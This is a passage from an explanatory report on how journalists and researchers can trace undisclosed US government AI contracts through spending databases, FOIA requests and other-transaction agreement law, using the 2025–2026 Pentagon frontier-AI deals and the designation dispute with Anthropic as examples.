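# What outsiders can reliably learn about undisclosed US government AI contracts

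## What a government AI contract contains and what is kept from the public

US government agencies buy AI from private companies, including chatbots for office work, software that matches faces at airports, and models that help military staff with intelligence and planning. Agencies rarely publish the full contracts. The public usually gets a press release, a few lines in a spending database, and whatever the company chooses to disclose about the limits on its product. Journalists, auditors and researchers who want more have to piece together the terms themselves.

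Most of the debate is about safeguard claims, which are public statements that a contract term, technical measure or practice limits the uses of an AI system. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, four developers of the most capable AI models. In 2026 it fell out with Anthropic over two such limits. Their dispute made an unusual amount of contract detail public, but much of the text is still undisclosed.

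### The parts of an agreement

A federal agreement is a bundle of documents more than a single one. Names and order vary, but most bundles have the parts below.

| Part | What it holds | What the public normally sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signature form | Parties, agreement number, date, total value, signatures | The data, through spending databases; seldom the form |
| Statement of work | The tasks, described in prose | A draft, if the agency advertised the purchase; seldom the final text |
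| Deliverables | What the company must hand over and when: software, reports, briefings, training | Little |
| Price | The total, and under it the price per licence, hour or unit | The total; unit prices mainly where a government catalogue lists them |
| Data rights | Who owns or may reuse the data, the software and the model's outputs | The wording of standard clauses, not of negotiated ones |
| Usage terms | What the agency may do with the system | The company's general policy, not a negotiated version |
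| Modifications | Numbered changes to terms, money or both | Number, date and amount; seldom the new wording |
| Attachments | Security rules, testing plans, licence terms | Almost nothing |

Outsiders can learn some of the data rights terms in a contract even when the contract itself is not public. Most federal contracts cite standard clauses by number, and anyone can look up the wording in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main purchasing rulebook. But the other terms are negotiated, and they can determine what an agency gets. For *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 44 contracts and agreements behind 13 AI purchases. One purchase was a system that assesses disaster damage for the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). FEMA officials could not share the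 system's outputs with state partners because they had not obtained the necessary rights at the time of the award.

Usage terms are easier to get wrong, because a company's published policy may not be the one that applies to the government. Anthropic has a public usage policy for its Claude models, but the companies that supply Claude to the Pentagon had agreed to a different one. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the military policy had fewer restrictions as of January 2026 and permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

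### Four ways to buy

The simplest form is a standard contract, which an agency awards directly to a vendor under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). The Department of Veterans Affairs awarded one for AI that screens veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thinking, after considering the options in existing government catalogues.

An agency in a hurry can instead place an order under an existing contract, often one that the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, has negotiated for agencies across the government. The order may be short and take most of its terms from this parent contract, so an outsider needs both documents. The parent contract's terms also constrain the agency. FEMA officials told GAO that they used an existing contract to meet deadlines for a tool that helps communities plan for disasters, and as a result could not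 require the vendor to test the system after the award.

Other-transaction agreements (OTAs) are binding federal agreements that are neither standard contracts nor grants and are exempt from much procurement law. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) used them for the 2025 awards. GAO has warned that OTAs may reduce accountability and transparency compared with contracts under the FAR. For example, outsiders cannot assume that an OTA includes the standard clauses.

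Purchases through a reseller are probably the hardest to see. The agency pays a software distributor, cloud provider or defence contractor, and the award names that company rather than the AI company that supplies it. The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security customers, through partner platforms since March 2025, four months before Anthropic had its own agreement with the CDAO. In a March 2026 memorandum, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, complained that Anthropic had questioned a military use of its technology. The terms he cited were in Anthropic's contract with "our Prime contractor", so a search for agreements between Anthropic and the Pentagon would not have found them.

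Agencies sometimes receive AI they did not order. GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor included a customer-service chatbot that was not in GSA's requirements.

### Ceiling and obligation

Most large agreements have both a ceiling, which is the most the government may spend under the agreement, and obligations, which are the money it has legally committed to pay. News reports often confuse the two.

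Suppose an agency signs a two-year agreement with a ceiling of $200 million and obligates $2 million on the day of signature. Six months later, modification P00001 adds $8 million, bringing obligations to $10 million, or 5 percent of the ceiling. If the project then shrinks and modification P00002 takes back $3 million, obligations fall to $7 million, while the ceiling stays at $200 million. Calling this "a $200 million contract" would describe the ceiling accurately but give a very poor idea of how much money the agency has committed. Likewise, the ceilings of the four Pentagon awards of 2025 add up to $800 million, but that total does not show how much the Pentagon has spent.

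### Why the text stays out of sight

The best-known reason for withholding contract information is classification, which officials apply when they judge that releasing the information would damage national security. It can cover a whole agreement or only the passages that name a mission or a network. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) could start with the inventories of AI uses on agencies' public websites when choosing its civilian cases, but for the Pentagon its auditors worked from a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities.

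The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) allows agencies to withhold trade secrets and confidential business information. This protects companies, whose unit prices and technical methods may be valuable to competitors. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* draws on more than 400 pages about the four 2025 deals, many of them heavily redacted, which the outlet obtained by suing under FOIA. Where later versions added deliverables, the government blacked out the descriptions, citing both military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

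No general rule requires agencies to post the text of their contracts, so they mostly don't. The lack of a requirement also limits sharing within the government. The White House budget office wants agencies to share what they learn from buying AI in a common online repository, but officials at four agencies, including the Pentagon, told GAO they were not prepared to do so because their own policies did not require them to collect those lessons. GAO thinks the information they are failing to share includes useful contract terms.

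The reason a text is unavailable affects whether an outsider can get it. An unposted document may need only a request, and a requester can contest a claim of confidentiality, but a properly classified passage will almost always stay redacted. The reasons can be hard to tell apart from outside. In July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the defense secretary about eight agreements for classified networks, complaining that the Pentagon had given no details of their substance beyond permission for all "lawful operational use" (Warren 2026). She asked for the full contract language, in unclassified form as far as practicable, so she evidently did not assume that the wording itself was secret.

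### The Pentagon's agreements, 2025–2026

OpenAI's award came first, in June 2025. On 14 July, CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million, for "agentic" work, in which an AI system carries out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. It is unclear from the announcement whether OpenAI's $200 million was the June award or a second one, and The Intercept dates all four original deals to July. Settling such a question requires agreement numbers rather than press releases.

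Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began that autumn, when the Pentagon wanted Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and told the company to drop every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. This language lets the government use a system for any purpose the law allows, with no further limits from the vendor.

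At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on the 27th. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep adversaries from sabotaging national security systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. The judge later pointed out the tension between treating the company as a danger and treating it as indispensable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused publicly on the 26th. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning, Michael had emailed Amodei about draft contract language, writing "I think we are very close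 here."

OpenAI had made its own deal for classified networks. The Intercept obtained an amended contract document dated 27 February, and OpenAI published a defence of the agreement the next day. The document suggests that the deal changed an existing agreement, although the press treated it as a new one. xAI also seems to have agreed terms in February, because Warren asks in her letter how they differ from the later ones.

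On 1 May the Pentagon announced a larger group of agreements for classified networks, with eight companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. MLex's *US DoD announces agreements with frontier AI companies for classified work* (2026), published at 13:32 GMT, and Martin's *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (2026) list only seven. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) explains that the Pentagon announced seven in the morning and added Oracle some hours later. The official release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, now names all eight. It is published by the Department of War, the name the Department of Defense has used since September 2025.

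The designation is still before two courts because the Pentagon acted under two statutes and Anthropic had to challenge each separately. In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures in March. On 27 August, she ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and set aside the designation under the first statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252. A government appeal was still open in October, according to Clearinghouse's case database entry, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

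The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, upholding the designation by two votes to one under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The full court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would. As of late November, the designation was void under one law and in force under the other, so a headline that a court has "overturned" it and one that a court has "upheld" it can both be correct.

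It is unclear even whether Anthropic lost its government contracts. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Clearinghouse's entry for the Washington case, reports that the Pentagon cancelled them after the March notice. But the government's lawyers argued in California this summer that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts, and Judge Lin attributed this to her injunction. The lawyers' statement is the better evidence, at least for the months before the September ruling.

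### Five questions about a deal

An outsider may want to know five things about an agreement like these, listed below from usually easiest to hardest to find out. A lawsuit can change the order. For example, Anthropic's two restrictions were in court records months before The Intercept published anything from the contract paperwork.

1. **Does it exist?** A press release or a database entry normally settles this. It gets difficult when the work is classified, or when the AI comes inside somebody else's product.
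2. **What does it cost?** The ceiling is often in the announcement. Obligations take some digging, and the share of a reseller's contract that reaches the AI company may be impossible to recover.
3. **What does it say?** This takes the executed version, the text that both parties signed, together with every later modification. Drafts circulate too, and can differ from it on the very point at issue.
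4. **What safeguards does it contain?** A summary will not do, since an exception or a definition can undo a prohibition. The relevant passage may also be missing: OpenAI's February amendment has a section on "System Oversight", and the government redacted all of it.
5. **Does anyone observe them?** A signed clause is a promise about conduct that takes place on closed networks. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual. The company cannot enforce them by technical means and has no direct view of how the Pentagon uses Claude, which on this question leaves the vendor not much better placed than the public.

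## Finding an award in federal spending databases

Federal spending databases are usually the best place to check whether an agreement exists and how much money the government has committed to it. They are free and very large. Agencies reported about $755 billion in purchases for fiscal year 2024, according to GAO's *Federal Spending Transparency* (2025). But the databases do not contain the contracts. The office that made the award fills in a form for each entry, and the form has no field for what the agency is permitted to do with an AI system.

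### How an award reaches the public

The data come from contracting officers, the officials who sign contracts for the government. For each award above a small-purchase threshold, the officer completes a contract action report in the Federal Procurement Data System (FPDS). The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 4.6* (2026) makes the officer responsible for the report's accuracy and gives them three business days after the award to complete it, or 30 days for some urgent purchases.

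The public can see the resulting records on two websites. SAM.gov, which GSA runs, has the award records. USAspending, which the Treasury runs, imports them and adds data from agencies' accounting systems, including outlays, the money paid. *About the Data* (2025), the site's guide to its sources, gives the example of a contract signed on a Thursday. The officer reports it by the following Tuesday, and it appears on USAspending two days later. Defense contracts take 90 days longer.

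USAspending matches payment records to recipient records by award number. If the numbers don't match, the site may show only the payments or only the recipient.

Anyone could search FPDS without an account, using a tool called ezSearch, until GSA shut the tool down on 24 February 2026. GSA's *FPDS.gov Decommissions on February 24, 2026* (2026) says that SAM.gov is now the only authoritative place to search and that users need a free account. Agencies still file their reports through FPDS, according to GSA's *Contract Awards in SAM.gov*, and GSA has told GAO that it expects to retire the system fully in fiscal year 2029.

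The change matters more to people who download records in bulk. GSA said in February that it would retire the old data feed over the summer and replace it with a new programming interface. According to GSA's comparison of the two, the new interface does not support searches by purchase description or by the name of the contracting or funding office. A researcher who used to request every record with "artificial intelligence" in its description now has to download a wider set and filter it.

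GSA suggests USAspending for people who don't want to create an account. The site is a poor substitute for finding frontier AI awards because it lacks most of the Pentagon's other-transaction agreements.

### Running a search

A search for a defense award should start with the list of new contracts that the Pentagon publishes at 5 p.m. each business day. The Pentagon's rule, *205.303 Announcement of contract awards*, requires offices to report awards with a face value of more than $9 million, excluding unexercised options. The Department of War's announcements page still gives the threshold as $7.5 million, so an award between the two figures may not appear. An announcement normally includes the contract number, which makes every later step easier.

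It also gives the company's legal name, which is often not the name on its products. The Pentagon's June 2025 announcement of its $200 million agreement, for example, named "OpenAI Public Sector LLC". Every registered contractor has a 12-character unique entity identifier (UEI), and OpenAI Public Sector's is VMHYEMJA9GF4. Searching by UEI avoids problems with misspellings and similar names, but it finds only that one legal entity, and a large company may have several. The award data include a separate field for the ultimate parent company's identifier, and searching by that can also find awards to sister companies.

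The next step is to sign in to SAM.gov, open the "Contracting" section and choose "Contract Awards". *Contract Award Data*, the site's help page, lists the filters. The UEI goes under "Entity". It is best to leave the date range wide and the award type unrestricted, since OTAs have their own category.

The filter for award numbers accepts partial numbers, and a Pentagon award number begins with the code of the office that made the award. Entering only "HB0001" should therefore bring up the awards of U.S. Cyber Command's procurement office, including any to AI companies the researcher had not thought to search for.

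Researchers can then search USAspending for the same UEI. For a standard contract, the site may show how much the agency has paid as well as how much it has obligated, and it has a tab for subawards.

Each modification has its own record. The original award is modification 0, and later records give the change in money, not the new total, so a reduction appears as a negative number.

Modifications that move no money are also worth checking because they may change the contract's terms. The FAR requires agencies to report a modification only if it changes data they have already reported, so a civilian agency arguably does not have to report one that changes only the usage terms. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 4* (2026) is stricter and requires officers to report every modification to a reportable contract, whatever the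 amount. A zero-dollar modification to a Pentagon contract shows that something changed, and researchers can use its number to request it. A gap in the numbering, such as P00001 followed by P00003, may mean that a modification is missing from the public data.

The last step is to search for the AI company as a subrecipient, meaning a company that another contractor pays to do part of the work. The main contractor, not the agency, must report each subaward of $30,000 or more by the end of the month after making it.

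### What the fields mean

The table covers the fields that matter most for an AI purchase, mainly as the Department of War defines them for its contracting officers.

| Field | What it records | What to watch for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Procurement instrument identifier | The award number | SAM.gov omits the hyphens |
| Date signed | When the officer signed or otherwise made the award | The 90-day delay runs from this date |
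| Effective date | When the period of work begins | It can come before the signature if the agency let work start early |
| Completion date | The end of the work ordered so far | Unexercised options can extend it |
| Action obligation | Money committed by this one action | For a modification, this is only the change |
| Base and exercised options value | The value of everything ordered so far | The agency may not have funded all of it |
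| Base and all options value | The most the award could be worth | This is the closest field to the ceiling |
| Contracting office and funding office | Who made the award, and whose need it meets | They can belong to different agencies |
| Description | A short summary in plain English | Often vague, or made up of codes |
| Place of performance | Where most of the work happens | It may differ from the company's address |

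No field on the form records usage terms, safeguards, data rights or testing requirements. Contracting officers send a PDF of a signed Pentagon contract to a separate internal system, Electronic Data Access, which payment offices and auditors use.

### An example: OpenAI and Cyber Command

A researcher looking for OpenAI's military work apart from its agreement with the CDAO can search for "OpenAI Public Sector." This leads to award HB0001-26-9-0001 from U.S. Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in cyberspace. HigherGov's *HB00012690001*, a page on a commercial site that republishes federal records, gives the details.

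The award is an OTA for a prototype. It began on 16 October 2025 and was due to end on 15 October 2026. Cyber Command obligated $3.5 million, which is also the agreement's ceiling. The command's Cyber Procurement Office made the award through a competitive process, for work in Columbia, Maryland. The page lists no subcontracts, and its only description of the work is "AI PLATFORM TRAINING".

This description could mean teaching staff to use an AI platform or training an AI model. The first reading is more likely because the record's product code, U012, belongs to the government's category for education and training services. But the code is weak evidence, since an official just picked it from a list.

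The record leaves out most of what someone interested in safeguards would want to know. It does not name the OpenAI product, give the number of users or show whether they work on a classified network. It also does not show whether OpenAI's public usage policy applies or whether the two sides negotiated a different one. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed amid degradation of transparency* describes the $3.5 million as OpenAI's largest public payout from the federal government, but the record shows only an obligation, so it is unclear whether Cyber Command has paid the money.

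Neither side seems to have announced the agreement. It was too small for the Pentagon's daily list, and the 90-day delay kept it out of public data until at least about 14 January 2026. When Poulson wrote about it that spring, the only earlier discussion by a human he had found was a LinkedIn post from Procure.FYI, a procurement analysis company. An announcement may still exist, but given the thresholds, it is unsurprising that he found none.

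Poulson also points out that the agreement was active on 2 March 2026, the day OpenAI stated that, according to the Pentagon, the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use its services. The record does not contradict this, because Cyber Command is a military command, not an intelligence agency. But Cyber Command and the NSA are close, and Paul Nakasone, now on OpenAI's board, used to run both at once. Readers of OpenAI's statement might well want to know about the agreement, and the database was practically the only place to find it.

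It is worth checking the record on SAM.gov before relying on a commercial copy. HigherGov's page lists Benjamin Cardin as a senator for the place of performance and John Sarbanes as its representative, but both left Congress in January 2025, nine months before the award. The error is harmless, but it shows that these sites mix their own data with the government's. A copy can also be out of date. If Cyber Command extended the agreement on its last day, the public will not see the extension until mid-January 2027.

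### Awards that a search misses

#### Recent defense awards

The Department of War withholds each report from the public and other agencies for 90 days after the award is signed, to reduce the risk to military operations. A search on 5 December 2026 would therefore find no defense award signed after 6 September. GovWin IQ's *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use* (2025), published on 1 December, omitted the July–September quarter because of the delay, and its market analysts had to wait until January for the figures.

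With the delay, an agreement signed on 1 May 2026, the day the Pentagon announced its deals for classified networks, would have become visible on 30 July. If it is still missing in December, the delay can't be the reason. The agreement might be classified, for example, or the parties might have written it as a modification to an older one.

Technical faults cause shorter delays. At the end of December 2025, SAM.gov announced in *Contract Award Data Processing Delay* (2025) that its search did not yet fully include records updated since December 26.

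#### Classified awards and hidden names

Agencies do not report an award to FPDS if the report would contain classified information or compromise national security. The Pentagon's instructions exclude contracts, agreements and orders "that are themselves classified", so an unclassified agreement can appear in the data even if it covers work on a classified network. People outside government cannot count the awards that agencies leave out under this exemption.

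Sometimes the award is public but the company's name is not. The Federal Acquisition Regulation lets contracting officers report a generic code in place of the contractor's unique entity identifier (UEI) when naming the company could endanger the mission, the contractor or the people receiving the goods or services. A search by company will miss the award, although a search by office, date or product code might still find it. The officer must put a written justification in the contract file, and the contract must include the company's real UEI.

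#### AI inside another company's contract

When an agency buys AI through a reseller or as part of a larger system, the AI company can appear only in the description or in a subaward report. Descriptions are unreliable, and *About the Data* warns that some consist of administrative codes or lack meaningful information.

Subaward reports cover only the first tier, the companies that the main contractor pays directly (Congressional Research Service, *Tracking Federal Awards*, 2026). Suppose an agency pays a software distributor, the distributor pays a cloud provider, and the cloud provider pays an AI company. Even if everyone follows the rules, the public data will show the distributor and perhaps the cloud provider, but not the AI company.

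In practice, many contractors don't report even the first tier of subcontracts. *Federal Information Transparency* (Arkin, 2026), a testimony to the Senate, describes GAO's review of two federal programmes that fund research by small businesses. GAO estimated that about 70 percent of the programmes' second-phase awards had at least one subcontractor or consultant, but only 10 percent of the awards it reviewed had any subaward data on USAspending. Some of that gap may be legitimate, because payments below $30,000 don't have to be reported. The programmes also aren't specific to AI, so the figures don't directly apply to a defence contractor that uses Claude or ChatGPT. Still, they suggest that the "0" beside subcontracts on the Cyber Command record is weak evidence that there were none.

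Subaward data can also contain false entries. GAO found a subaward of $1 quintillion, far more than the world's annual economic output. Poulson reports that the official data include two fake subawards to OpenAI, of $1 each. Ronald Lovelace, a security researcher, inserted them to show that it was possible, and says he reported the problem to GSA's inspector general in mid-2025. A $1 subaward is suspicious because it is far below the $30,000 reporting threshold, but Lovelace says he could have entered any amount. A subaward record is therefore a lead to confirm with the main contractor or the agency, and doesn't prove on its own that a deal exists.

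#### Purchases too small or too cheap to report

SAM.gov's award data start at about $10,000, so a few chatbot subscriptions bought with a government purchase card will not normally appear under the AI company's name. Discounts make such gaps more common. OpenAI's latest government-wide offer through GSA, for example, sets the licence fee at $0, although agencies still pay for usage. Many officials can therefore use a product even when there is little spending to record.

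#### Agencies that don't report

Arkin testified that 49 of the 152 agencies in the government's consolidated accounts for fiscal year 2022 did not report to USAspending. More than 20 of them were in the executive branch and had over $5 billion in combined net outlays. Many may have no legal duty to report, but GAO found that neither the Treasury nor the White House budget office has clear responsibility for deciding which agencies must.

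The amount is small by federal standards, but it matters to anyone researching a particular body. *About the Data* lists entities that do not report, including the Postal Service, the Federal Reserve, the federal courts, Congress and an account that funds the management of the intelligence agencies. Searching USAspending for AI at any of these would be nearly pointless.

### How accurate the records are

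Agencies are supposed to check samples of their own data every year and certify the results to the White House budget office. In its 2025 review, GAO found that only 36 of the 70 agencies that reported to FPDS for fiscal year 2023 had confirmed completing the required quality report. Another 23 had not completed one, and 11 did not answer GAO's requests for a copy.

The 34 agencies that did not file reports accounted for only 0.26 percent of the money, almost $2 billion out of $759.2 billion. The bigger problem is probably the large agencies, which filed reports but often did them badly. GAO examined 24 of the reports and found that none met all the requirements. Nineteen were late, and two did not certify that officers had entered their data on time. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that accuracy rates at the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Department of Health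 and Human Services fell below 95 percent.

Some agencies have since improved their procedures. Health and Human Services, for example, now requires extra staff training when a field's accuracy is 95 percent or lower. As of August 2026, the White House budget office had not acted on any of GAO's five recommendations to it.

GAO was studying whether agencies check their data, and its findings do not measure what share of awards is missing. Researchers can expect mistakes in individual fields. HigherGov's copy of the record for OpenAI's June 2025 agreement, *HQ08832590012*, lists the place of performance as Las Vegas, but according to the description on the same page, the work will mainly take place in the Washington area. Someone filtering by location could easily miss the award.

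### What an empty result is worth

An award's entry in a federal spending database is strong evidence that the award exists, although entries are occasionally fake or mistaken. Finding no entry is much weaker evidence that there is no award, and its strength depends on how likely the search was to find the award if it did exist.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an agency has a contract with a certain AI company. If the agency is civilian and would have bought directly, a search might find 90 percent of such contracts, so an empty result should lower the estimate to about 9 percent. If the agency is military and probably bought through a reseller, a search might find only 20 percent of them, so an empty result should lower the estimate only to about 44 percent.

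If a search would find a fraction *p* of the contracts that exist, an empty result multiplies the odds that there is a contract by 1 − *p*. Nobody knows *p* for AI purchases, but it is probably low for classified work and purchases through resellers.

It also helps to test the search on an award known to exist. If a search for OpenAI Public Sector on SAM.gov doesn't return HB00012690001, the problem is in the filters or the site, and an empty result for another company is very weak evidence that it has no award. Searching under the names of likely resellers, and searching again after 90 days, will catch some awards the first search missed.

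Anyone who publishes an empty result should say exactly what they searched and when. Readers can check the statement "On 5 December 2026, SAM.gov listed no award to this company's UEI," but no database can support the broader claim that "the Pentagon has no contract with this company." If the search was for a defense award, the statement should add that the data stop in early September.

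## Reading the record of an other-transaction agreement

The Pentagon's 2025 awards to OpenAI and Google are other-transaction agreements (OTAs), so outsiders can't fill in missing terms from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). But the law that permits OTAs sets some conditions, and a reader who knows them can infer more from a record with few details.

### Who may sign one, and for what

The Pentagon's authority to make these agreements comes from two sections of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*. Section 4021 covers basic, applied and advanced research. Section 4022, *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, covers prototypes, and the Pentagon called the frontier AI awards prototypes. The secretaries of the military departments, the directors of two Pentagon technology agencies and any other official the defense secretary designates may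 use section 4022. The law doesn't mention the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, so its authority presumably comes from a designation.

Congress defined "prototype" broadly, to include a proof of concept, a business process, agile development and "a pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes". A chatbot that millions of people already use can therefore qualify, so the word "prototype" in a record is poor evidence that a system is experimental.

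A prototype agreement must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- A nontraditional defense contractor or a nonprofit research institution plays a significant part.
- Every significant participant is a small business or a nontraditional defense contractor.
- At least a third of the money comes from outside the federal government.
- The agency's senior procurement executive finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement.

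A "nontraditional" company is, roughly, one that for at least a year has not held a Pentagon contract fully subject to the federal cost accounting standards, which govern how contractors calculate and allocate their costs. The company can be large and can already do business with the government. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) counts Microsoft as nontraditional, with $1.7 billion in OTA obligations over four years.

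Larger agreements need approvals, which create documents that researchers can request. If the Pentagon expects a prototype to cost more than $100 million, the head of the contracting activity must state in writing that the project meets the conditions and that an OTA is essential to its success. Above $500 million, a more senior official must usually approve it, and the congressional defense committees must get 30 days' notice. Each of the four 2025 awards has a $200 million ceiling, which suggests that a written determination exists for each. Together they exceed $500 million, but the notice requirement applies to each agreement separately, so the Pentagon probably didn't have to notify Congress.

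Agreements that provide for more than $5 million in payments must normally let GAO examine the company's records. The rule exempts a company that had no other agreement allowing a government audit in the previous year. Some AI companies were new to government work in 2025 and might have qualified for this exemption. Officials can also waive the rule if they notify Congress and GAO first. The spending databases have no field for the clause that gives GAO this access.

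### What the parties can negotiate

Officials and companies start an OTA with what GAO calls a "blank sheet of paper". They can exchange draft language and revise it together, which the FAR restricts during a competition for a standard contract. Some rules still apply, including the procurement ethics laws and a requirement to use competition for prototype agreements "to the maximum extent practicable".

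Termination rights are among the terms that can differ between an OTA and a standard contract. The government can end a standard contract unilaterally, but the contractor generally can't. Pentagon officials told GAO that some OTAs allow either side to end the agreement, so a company can withdraw without the government's consent. This right could matter as much as the usage terms to an AI company that objects to a military use of its model, but the public record doesn't show whether the company has it.

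### From prototype to production

An OTA for a prototype can lead to a much larger purchase without another competition. Under section 4022(f), the Pentagon may give the participants a follow-on production award if it chose them competitively and they completed the prototype successfully. It may do so even if it didn't mention production in the original request for proposals. The follow-on can be another OTA or a standard contract, and the U.S. Code's definition includes putting the results of a prototype into "continued or expanded use".

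If an agency holds a competition for a $2 million AI pilot and decides that the pilot succeeded, it can buy the same system for the whole department without holding another competition. If the follow-on purchase would cost more than $100 million, a senior official must justify it in writing and notify the congressional defense committees, so committee staff may know about it before the public does.

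Outsiders can't rely on spending data to link a prototype to the production award that follows. GAO found that the Pentagon tracks production OTAs, which came to $2 billion in fiscal year 2024, but has no systematic way to track standard contracts that follow from prototypes. It asks its offices to report these by hand. In the 2023 figures, officials listed 48 standard production contracts, but GAO found that only seven qualified. The Pentagon said it had accidentally left a field out of its data request. GAO recommended a proper tracking process, and the Pentagon agreed.

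Anyone watching for a follow-on should search by the company's identifier as well as the prototype's award number, because a standard production contract would have a new number and its record may not refer to the prototype.

One proposal in Congress to loosen these rules further, the FoRGED Act, would have let the Pentagon award production OTAs without a prototype first. According to War on the Rocks, the defense act for fiscal year 2026 dropped the expansion of OTA authority. The text of section 4022 in PolicyRisk's *Authority of the Department of Defense to Carry Out Certain Prototype Projects* shows only an editorial change from that act.

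The act did make it easier to avoid a second competition by another route, the commercial solutions opening, which is a general call for proposals that the Pentagon uses to buy commercial technology. Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* explains that the Pentagon can now make follow-on awards without competition for all commercial products and services, not only "innovative" ones as before. These awards can also be OTAs, according to Nextgov's *NDAA* (2026). The rules may change again, since the House Armed Services Committee's *HR 8800 National Defense Authorization Act For Fiscal Year 2027 Chairman Mark* has a section headed "Amendment to Other Transaction Authority".

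### The case for OTAs and the case against

The Pentagon's main argument for OTAs is that they attract companies that would otherwise stay away. Some companies don't want to build an accounting system just for the government, wait months for an award or risk losing control of their intellectual property. An OTA lets them negotiate all of this, including data rights. This probably matters to a frontier AI company, whose main asset is its model.

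Officials also say OTAs are faster. One told GAO that companies usually submit proposals one to two months after a solicitation, compared with three to six months for a standard contract. But negotiating every term takes time, and award times in GAO's sample ranged from about one to 16 months. The Pentagon's own guide calls it a myth that OTAs are always faster.

It is hard to tell how well OTAs attract new companies. About 94 percent of the money from fiscal years 2021 to 2024 went to agreements in which at least one nontraditional contractor played a significant part. But the nontraditional company may have been a subcontractor, and the Pentagon doesn't know how much of the $59 billion such companies received. In most of the weapons projects GAO examined, the main contractor was a traditional one such as Raytheon or Lockheed Martin.

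The case against OTAs is that much of what attracts companies to them also makes them harder to oversee. An OTA may lack the standard clause that gives auditors access to cost data, and it leaves fewer formal documents for outsiders to find. Officials seem to share some of these concerns. Ten of the 18 weapons projects GAO reviewed planned to switch to standard contracts for production, partly to give the government more insight into costs. One official who had signed a production OTA thought the government would have got a better deal under a standard contract.

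The Pentagon nevertheless increased its obligations through OTAs from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024, of which more than $16 billion was for prototypes. In March 2025 the defense secretary made OTAs the default for projects on the Pentagon's software acquisition pathway, and in April the president ordered the department to prefer them. Many of the military AI agreements that researchers find are therefore likely to be OTAs.

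### Consortia and the missing company

Half of the Pentagon's prototype OTA money from fiscal years 2021 to 2024 went through consortia, which are groups of companies, universities and nonprofits organised around a technology area. One consortium, the Information Warfare Research Project, had 810 members. A separate organisation, usually a nonprofit, manages each consortium, circulates the government's requests to members and receives the money.

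When an agreement goes through a consortium, the database may list only the consortium's manager and not the company that does the work. Advanced Technology International, which manages several consortia, therefore appears as the Pentagon's largest OTA vendor, with $15.5 billion over four years, although it passed most of that on to members. An AI company that built something with part of the money might not appear at all.

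In June 2022, the government added fields to identify the companies doing the work. GAO checked 2,431 relevant records from the next two full fiscal years and found that 84 percent listed the right consortium members. The other 395, covering about $911 million, listed the consortium manager as the company doing the work.

Much of the remaining problem comes from how the Pentagon sets up these agreements. If each project gets its own award number, the officer can enter the company doing the work. But sometimes the Pentagon signs one base agreement with the consortium and adds every project as a modification. The database then copies the base agreement's details into each modification, and the officer can't enter a different company. A researcher could therefore read every public modification without learning who did the work.

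The officials who handle the agreements keep the companies' names in their files. A researcher who finds a consortium award whose description mentions AI can use the modification number to ask the agency for the project award and the name of the company. Congress has sought similar information for years. A 2021 law required the Pentagon to set up procedures for identifying the organisations that work on individual projects, and a 2024 law gave it a year to start tracking awards to small and nontraditional companies, including those made through consortia.

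None of this affects the OpenAI and Google awards, which name the companies directly.

### The $77.5 billion missing from USAspending

A direct award can still be missing from USAspending. Arkin testified in March 2026 that GAO had identified $77.5 billion in Pentagon OTAs for fiscal years 2021 to 2025 that were listed on SAM.gov but not on USAspending. This is probably most of the Pentagon's OTA money over those five years, since the total for the first four was $62.9 billion, adjusted for inflation.

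The gap comes from an unclear law. The Federal Funding Accountability and Transparency Act of 2006 requires agencies to publish their "federal awards" and lists types such as grants, contracts and purchase orders. OTAs are not on the list, but the law doesn't exclude them either. The two offices that oversee the reporting interpreted this differently:

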